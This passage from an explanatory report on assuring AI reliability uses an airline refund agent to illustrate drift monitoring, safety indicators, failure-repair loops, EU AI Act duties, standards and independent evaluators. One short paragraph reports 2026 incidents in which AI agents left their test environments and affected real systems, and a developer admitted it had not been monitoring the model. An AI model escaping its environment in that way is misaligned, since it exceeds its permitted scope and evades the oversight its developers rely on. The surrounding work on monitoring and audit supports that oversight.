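*Drift* is a change in the data a system receives, or in the relationship between its inputs and the right outputs. Monitoring software detects the first kind by comparing recent inputs with those from training or testing and raising an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. In the earlier example, a rise in group bookings from 1% to 10% of requests was enough by itself to make the agent miss its target. The airline would receive about 33 group bookings a day instead of three, and could notice within a day. But monitoring inputs would not reveal that the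 airline had rewritten its fare rules, because passengers' requests might look the same as before.

Drift alarms take little computation, but staff have to investigate them. If the airline checked 20 measures every day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would have about 73 false alarms a year. At two hours each, these would take almost 150 hours of staff time. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would reduce the number to about seven, but the airline would be slower to notice real changes. Pan and colleagues recommend choosing the method according to the consequences of false alarms and delay. For the refund agent, a reasonable compromise would be sensitive alarms for changes that could lead to disclosures, and less sensitive ones for changes that affect only small payments.

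### Safety performance indicators

A monitor is more useful if the airline has decided in advance what each alarm means. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires *safety performance indicators* (SPIs) for this purpose. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a particular claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators give warning of it. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. The refund agent might have these:

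| Claim | Indicator | Type | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent meets its error target | Serious errors in 12 months | Lagging | 19 | Withdraw the claim and investigate |
| The agent rarely attempts an overpayment | Blocked overpayments in a week | Leading | 19 | Have staff review payments |
| Requests resemble the tests | Group bookings in a day | Leading | 10 | Send group bookings to staff |
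| Staff can stop a faulty agent | Time taken in a monthly drill | Leading | 1 hour | Retrain staff and repeat the drill |

The standard also requires companies to record which version of the system produced the data. Otherwise, good results from an earlier version could obscure problems in a new one.

Under UL 4600, crossing a threshold means the claim is false. This is too strong for random counts, since an agent that exactly meets its target has a 4% chance of making 19 or more serious errors in a year. A claim can also be false while its indicator stays below the threshold, so Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If serious errors keep occurring without warning from the leading indicators, the airline has chosen the wrong ones. Ratiu and colleagues developed this argument from the standard and did not test it on a fleet, so it doesn't show how often the indicators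 give enough warning.

### From a failure to a repair

Engineers use a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system* (FRACAS) to make sure that a failure leads to a repair and that someone checks whether the repair worked. For the refund agent, the loop might run as follows:

1. **Record the event and its exposure.** A passenger who paid 400 Canadian dollars receives £400, almost twice the fare. Staff record the agent's version, prompt, tools and actions. They search the logs and find six such errors in 1,200 foreign-currency requests over two months.
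2. **Classify it.** This is a serious failure of the wrong-payment type, and it arose where the agent connects to the booking system.
3. **Find the cause.** After an update, the booking system stopped sending the currency. The agent assumed pounds, and the payment check compared only the numbers.
4. **Repair it.** The airline blocks any payment without a stated currency.
5. **Retest.** Staff replay the six failures, try new foreign-currency requests, and confirm that valid refunds still go through.
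6. **Compare failure rates.** Over the next two months, the agent makes no such errors in another 1,200 foreign-currency requests.

If the repair had done nothing, the chance of no errors in those 1,200 requests would be about 0.2%. The absence of errors is therefore strong evidence of improvement, but by the zero-failure bound, the error rate on foreign-currency requests could still be as high as one in 400.

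Comparisons like this can mislead if the airline makes repairs only after bad months. An agent that averages one serious error a month will occasionally make four, and the next month will probably be better whatever the airline does. The airline should compare longer periods and focus on the kind of request the repair affects.

Repairing an AI system can mean retraining the model or changing its permissions. The airline could have trained the agent to ask about missing currencies, but blocking the payment is easier to verify and keeps the existing evidence about the model valid. Pan and colleagues would record the cumulative number of failures, N(t), along with the versions of the model and tools. If N(t) rises more slowly after each repair for the same amount of use, the system shows *reliability growth*. They would also treat any change a self-improving system makes to itself as a repair,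 with its own version number, independent tests and a comparison of failures before and after.

In 2026, AI agents left their test environments and affected real systems in several incidents. After one of them, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It also made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing (Constantin, 2026).

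### Assurance cases that change during use

Indicators and failure reports can show that part of an assurance case is wrong, but someone still has to work out how much the risk has changed. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes updating the risk estimate from operating data. Denney and Pai are particularly concerned about *practical drift*, in which people gradually relax safeguards to improve performance and, because they see no accidents, don't notice that the risk is increasing. At the airline, staff might start approving large refunds without reading them while the finance department raises the payment cap. Each change could seem harmless until a large wrong payment got through.

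Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. One safeguard switches off the camera system when it becomes unreliable. In invented test data, this safeguard works in 24 of 32 trials, or 75%. The operator then relaxes it, and it works in only six of ten uses. Combining the results gives

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%

Denney and Pai put this figure into their risk model, along with a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. The estimated probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises by 49%, but the risk stays in the "low" category. After the operator relaxes a second safeguard, the estimate is 15 times the original and exceeds the approved level. Comparing each new estimate with the original therefore gives an earlier warning than checking the risk category.

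However, the early warning is not very reliable. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would have about a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten. Combining the data also assumes that the old tests are still relevant after the operator has changed the safeguard. If they aren't, the true figure could be much lower than 71%. Denney and Pai acknowledge that their software does not yet carry the uncertainty in these estimates through to the final risk.

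*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a pattern of "continuous recertification", in which monitoring prompts new safety evaluations and updates to the evidence. Much of this work is still at an early stage. For example, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a framework for a system's whole life, but its case study of a nuclear inspection robot covers only the design stage.

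*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the method applied to BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a product in use that drives a car in limited conditions and asks the driver to take over when necessary. The engineers first set safety requirements from early estimates, such as how often a dangerous situation arises. They then collect data to check the estimates, and may have to revise the requirements.

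In one worked example, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. The engineers assume that this happens once every 50 hours of driving, that a collision is certain if the system does not react, and that one collision in ten causes an injury of the relevant severity. They allow one such injury per billion hours, so the system may fail to react at most once in two million encounters:

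(1/50) × (1/2,000,000) × (1/10) = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour

If field data showed that the situation arose every ten hours instead, the system would have to fail no more than once in ten million encounters. A car that met the original requirement might no longer be safe enough, even though the car had not changed.

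## What do standards and laws require, and who checks?

So far, the airline has set its own limits and chosen its own methods. A standard or law can restrict those choices by requiring a measured failure rate, a process for managing risk, or an argued case that the system is acceptable. General AI rules mostly require a process, while transport standards often require an argued case as well.

| Instrument | Measured reliability | Risk process | Argued case |
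|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary, US) | Recommends tests but sets no limit | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (organisations that make or use AI) | Sets no limit | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Tests against thresholds the provider chooses | Yes | No, but extensive documents |
| UL 4600 (self-driving cars and other autonomous products) | Indicators with thresholds the company chooses | Yes | Yes |
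| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Targets the company derives from its safety analysis | Yes | Yes |
| EN 50126 (railways) | Targets for each system | Yes | Yes |
| ISO 14971 (medical devices) | Sets no limit | Yes | No |

None of these standards or laws sets one maximum failure rate for every AI system. This is reasonable, because a rate that suits a refund agent would be far too high for a car's brakes. The company that makes or uses the system usually has to choose the rate.

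### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

The NIST framework is advice for organisations of any kind. According to Ziosi and colleagues, an organisation that follows it specifies why it is developing a system, who the stakeholders are and which features of the setting matter. The framework also recommends demonstrating before deployment that the system is valid and reliable, but it lets the organisation decide how much risk is tolerable. An airline could follow it faithfully whether it accepted one serious error in 100 refunds or one in 10,000.

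ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for *AI management systems*, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, so a supplier can show customers a certificate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (Annex III). Annex III does not list refunds, so the refund agent is probably not high-risk. The main duty would be to make sure passengers know they are dealing with an AI system.

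If the same airline used AI to rank applicants for cabin crew jobs, the ranking tool would be high-risk. Its *provider*, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, would have to meet several requirements that correspond to the three fields.

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, which covers risk management, requires the provider to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the tool's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and overall. The provider must also test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand.

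The Act therefore requires a numerical threshold but leaves the provider to choose it. A provider could allow the tool to wrongly reject 2% of qualified applicants, or 10%, as long as the threshold is "appropriate to the intended purpose". Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If hiring managers accept the ranking without reading any applications, the provider has to address this only as far as a better design or clearer instructions would help.

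The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires the provider to declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions, which lets buyers compare products. The article suggests backups as one way to make a system robust, though a backup that runs on the same model may fail at the same time.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers to have a quality management system. BSI, Britain's national standards body, describes this system as covering design, data, testing, documentation, changes and monitoring after sale. Article 72 requires providers to carry out this monitoring, and Article 9 requires them to use the results to reassess the risks. Reliability engineers use a similar loop to identify failures and repair them.

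Together, these articles cover most of what an assurance case needs, except the argument. A provider can comply by compiling a file of test results, risk records and procedures without explaining why they make the tool acceptable, so an inspector has to reconstruct the reasoning. A provider that also wrote an assurance case would make the file easier to check, and would probably find some of its gaps before an inspector does.

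### When the rules apply, and where the standards are

None of these requirements applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

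Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. This will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

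The regulation gives late standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the European Commission asked in May 2023 for these standards to be ready by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

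By October 2026 only EN 18286, on quality management, had reached this status. It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It mainly supports compliance with Article 17, although CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that wrote it, say in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". A provider that follows the standard still gets no presumption that its risks are acceptable or its accuracy appropriate.

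The other standards were still in development. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several were expected only by April 2027 and that the Commission was drafting interim guidance in case they were late. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must also review each finished standard before the standard can give a presumption of compliance. EN 18286 took at least eleven weeks to go from publication to recognition. At that pace, providers of hiring tools would have about five months to apply a standard finished in April 2027.

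The people who write these standards will largely decide what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. In November 2026, the Ombudsman announced a request for the Commission to make the work more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

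General-purpose models come under separate rules. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models, and it points developers to a code of practice instead. According to the Parliament's briefing, developers who follow the code are not presumed to comply with the rules.

### Cars, railways and medical devices

UL 4600 requires the maker of a self-driving car to write a safety case. The standard doesn't prescribe a design or a number of test miles, so the maker has to argue that its own choices are good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car industry's existing safety standards to AI components and also requires an assurance argument. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and can later replace with one.

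The reliability targets in this industry help explain why it needs arguments as well as tests. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in several industries. One of them, a software architect for driver-assistance systems, aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or more than three years for a fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night. Tests before launch cannot establish such a rate, so the company also has to argue from the design.

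In the same interviews, a manager at a national ministry said that 94% of its staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing the relevant policies. Eighteen interviews can't show what is typical of each sector, but the contrast illustrates how few AI users work under rules like those for car safety.

European railways already have a process that engineers could adapt for AI. Before making a significant change, a railway company has to define the system, analyse its hazards and show that it has controlled them. EN 50126 applies the same process to reliability, availability and maintainability by widening the definition of risk. In *Towards AI trustworthiness assessment framework for railway applications*, Ladj and Boussif (2025) propose widening the definition again to include matters such as fairness, privacy and transparency.

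They would assess an AI system at four levels. For software that detects obstacles in front of a driverless train, these might be:

| Level | What to assess | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Management of AI and data | Does the railway track how trustworthy its AI systems are? |
| Railway application | Hazards in operation | Could the train hit a person on the track? |
| AI component | Software, sensors and computer together | Does the camera work in fog? |
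| AI model | Performance and development | How many obstacles does the neural network miss in test images? |

In Ladj and Boussif's framework, engineers turn the safety goals for the whole application into requirements for the component and the model, then use results from those lower levels to check the goals. This is a sensible way to connect a score on test images to a danger on the track. However, the framework leaves out the criteria for accepting a risk, which may be the hardest part. A railway can set a limit on deaths per year, but it is less clear how much unfairness is acceptable or how to weigh it against a delay. Ladj and Boussif have not yet tried the framework on a real application.

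ISO 14971 is a process standard for medical devices, a strictly regulated field. For example, a company that sells software to detect tumours in scans must put hazards such as a missed tumour through the usual risk process and keep monitoring the software after the sale. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and doesn't have to write an assurance case. EU law also requires an outside assessment for most devices of this kind, and from August 2028 the assessors will have to check whether the device meets the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment.

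The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, but the EU must take them into account when it writes the rules for those sectors. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into this group, so the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### A certified process is not a certified product

A process certificate shows that an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them, while a product certificate shows that a particular system meets stated requirements. Buyers can easily mistake one for the other, especially when a supplier prints "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" next to the name of its AI agent.

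Suppose the refund agent's supplier has a written rule to test every new version on 1,000 requests and release it only if it makes no serious errors. An auditor checks the records, finds that the supplier has always followed the rule, and renews its certificate. An agent that makes one serious error in 1,000 requests, ten times the airline's limit, would pass this test 37% of the time, so the supplier could deserve its certificate and still sell the airline an unacceptable agent.

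A better procedure would make this less likely, but nobody can tell how much less without testing the agent. Even an excellent supplier doesn't know which fares the airline sells or how its passengers write. In the railway framework, the certificate would be evidence about the organisation, and the other three levels would still need separate evidence.

Process certificates have an advantage when products change often. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, a product certificate for one version is soon out of date, but a process certificate still gives some evidence of how the supplier will treat the next version. The airline should therefore want both, but give more weight to tests of the version it is running.

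Under *Annex VII* of the AI Act, an outside body first assesses the provider's quality management system, then separately examines the technical documentation for each AI system and issues a certificate for that system. If the provider plans a change that could affect compliance, the same body has to assess it.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of compliance with the Act either. The EU's AI Office said in May 2024 that the standard did not completely match the Act, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith's newsletter post on the draft of EN 18286. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to start again, because BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) maps the Act's duties to an existing management system.

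### Who checks?

For most Annex III uses, the provider checks its own work. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for every category on the list except biometrics, such as face recognition. Under this procedure, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation. No outsider has to examine the hiring tool before it goes on sale, though public authorities can investigate it later.

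Internal teams know the system best and have full access to it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Companies can reduce this conflict of interest by separating roles. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, analyses a part of the code that requires developers of general-purpose models to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. If different people hold these roles, the person who wants to release a model doesn't also decide whether the evidence is good enough, though they all still work for the same company.

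#### Notified bodies

A *notified body* is an organisation, often a private company, that an EU country has designated to assess products. Under the AI Act, providers of biometric systems must use one unless they fully apply harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can issue as a substitute. If neither exists when the rules start to apply, all of these providers will need a notified body.

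Notified bodies have strong powers on paper. They can get full access to training and test data where they need it, demand further tests, run their own, and enter the provider's premises for audits. They can examine the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient. They must refuse a certificate if the system doesn't comply.

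The independence of these bodies is less secure, because the provider generally chooses which one to use. A provider could look for a lenient one, although it must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another, which stops it from trying several at once.

Competent bodies may be scarce too. The 2026 amendment requires each body to state which kinds of AI it is applying to assess. AI agents come under a catch-all code for "other emerging AI technologies", so a body that qualified for agents might have gained its experience on a quite different technology.

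#### Commercial auditors

Anyone can hire an auditor for a system that the law doesn't cover. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected that the figure would exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removed barriers to the adoption of AI, which implies growth of about 30% a year. Independent firms made up only a small part of this market, but the department considered them particularly important for companies without their own expertise.

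These figures measure the market's contribution to the economy, not the quality of its audits. An auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to please the client, and a buyer without expertise can't easily tell a careful audit from a superficial one. The roadmap is also a policy of the Starmer government, which has since left office.

In the United States, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments they signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know what those standards contain. An audit of internal controls would be closer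 to certifying a process than a model.

#### Evaluators inside the company

Some frontier model developers have given outsiders much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

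OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This access addresses a serious weakness of outside reviews. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether the company lacked a proper risk analysis or had not published one, but an evaluator inside the company could have asked. Someone who sees the work every day may also notice problems that never reach a formal report.

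An evaluator's right to publish matters just as much. If a company could block unfavourable reports, the public would see only favourable ones whether or not the model was safe, so the reports would be worthless as evidence. Anthropic has avoided this problem with METR by promising not to veto its reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker publication rights, so when they publish nothing, it is harder to know why.

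Developers have good reasons for some limits on what evaluators publish. A full report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals, and details of how a company protects its models could help thieves steal them. Evaluators may also see trade secrets or users' private conversations. A short delay can give the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. But the company decides what counts as confidential, and it may see embarrassing findings that way. Delays also do more harm when models change quickly. If the developer will replace a model in four months, a two-month delay halves the time in which a report on that model is useful.

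One safeguard would be to let evaluators state publicly that a redaction or delay has affected their conclusions, without revealing what the company removed. A second independent person, bound by the same secrecy, could review disputed redactions.

The comparison with bank examiners is a little generous to METR, because bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. Evaluators who might lose that access have a reason to be tactful, and those who share an office with a team for months may come to share its assumptions. Notified bodies have the legal power to refuse a certificate but know much less about how the developer works day to day. A public body with a regulator's legal powers and METR's level of access would be stronger than either, provided it could hire people with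 enough expertise.

The airline can apply the same tests to whoever checks its refund agent. It could pay an auditor the same fee whatever the result, let the auditor choose the test requests, and have the report sent to the person who accepts the residual risk, not to the team that bought the agent. Its contract with the supplier should give the auditor access to the logs, because without them the auditor could do little more than read the supplier's certificates.
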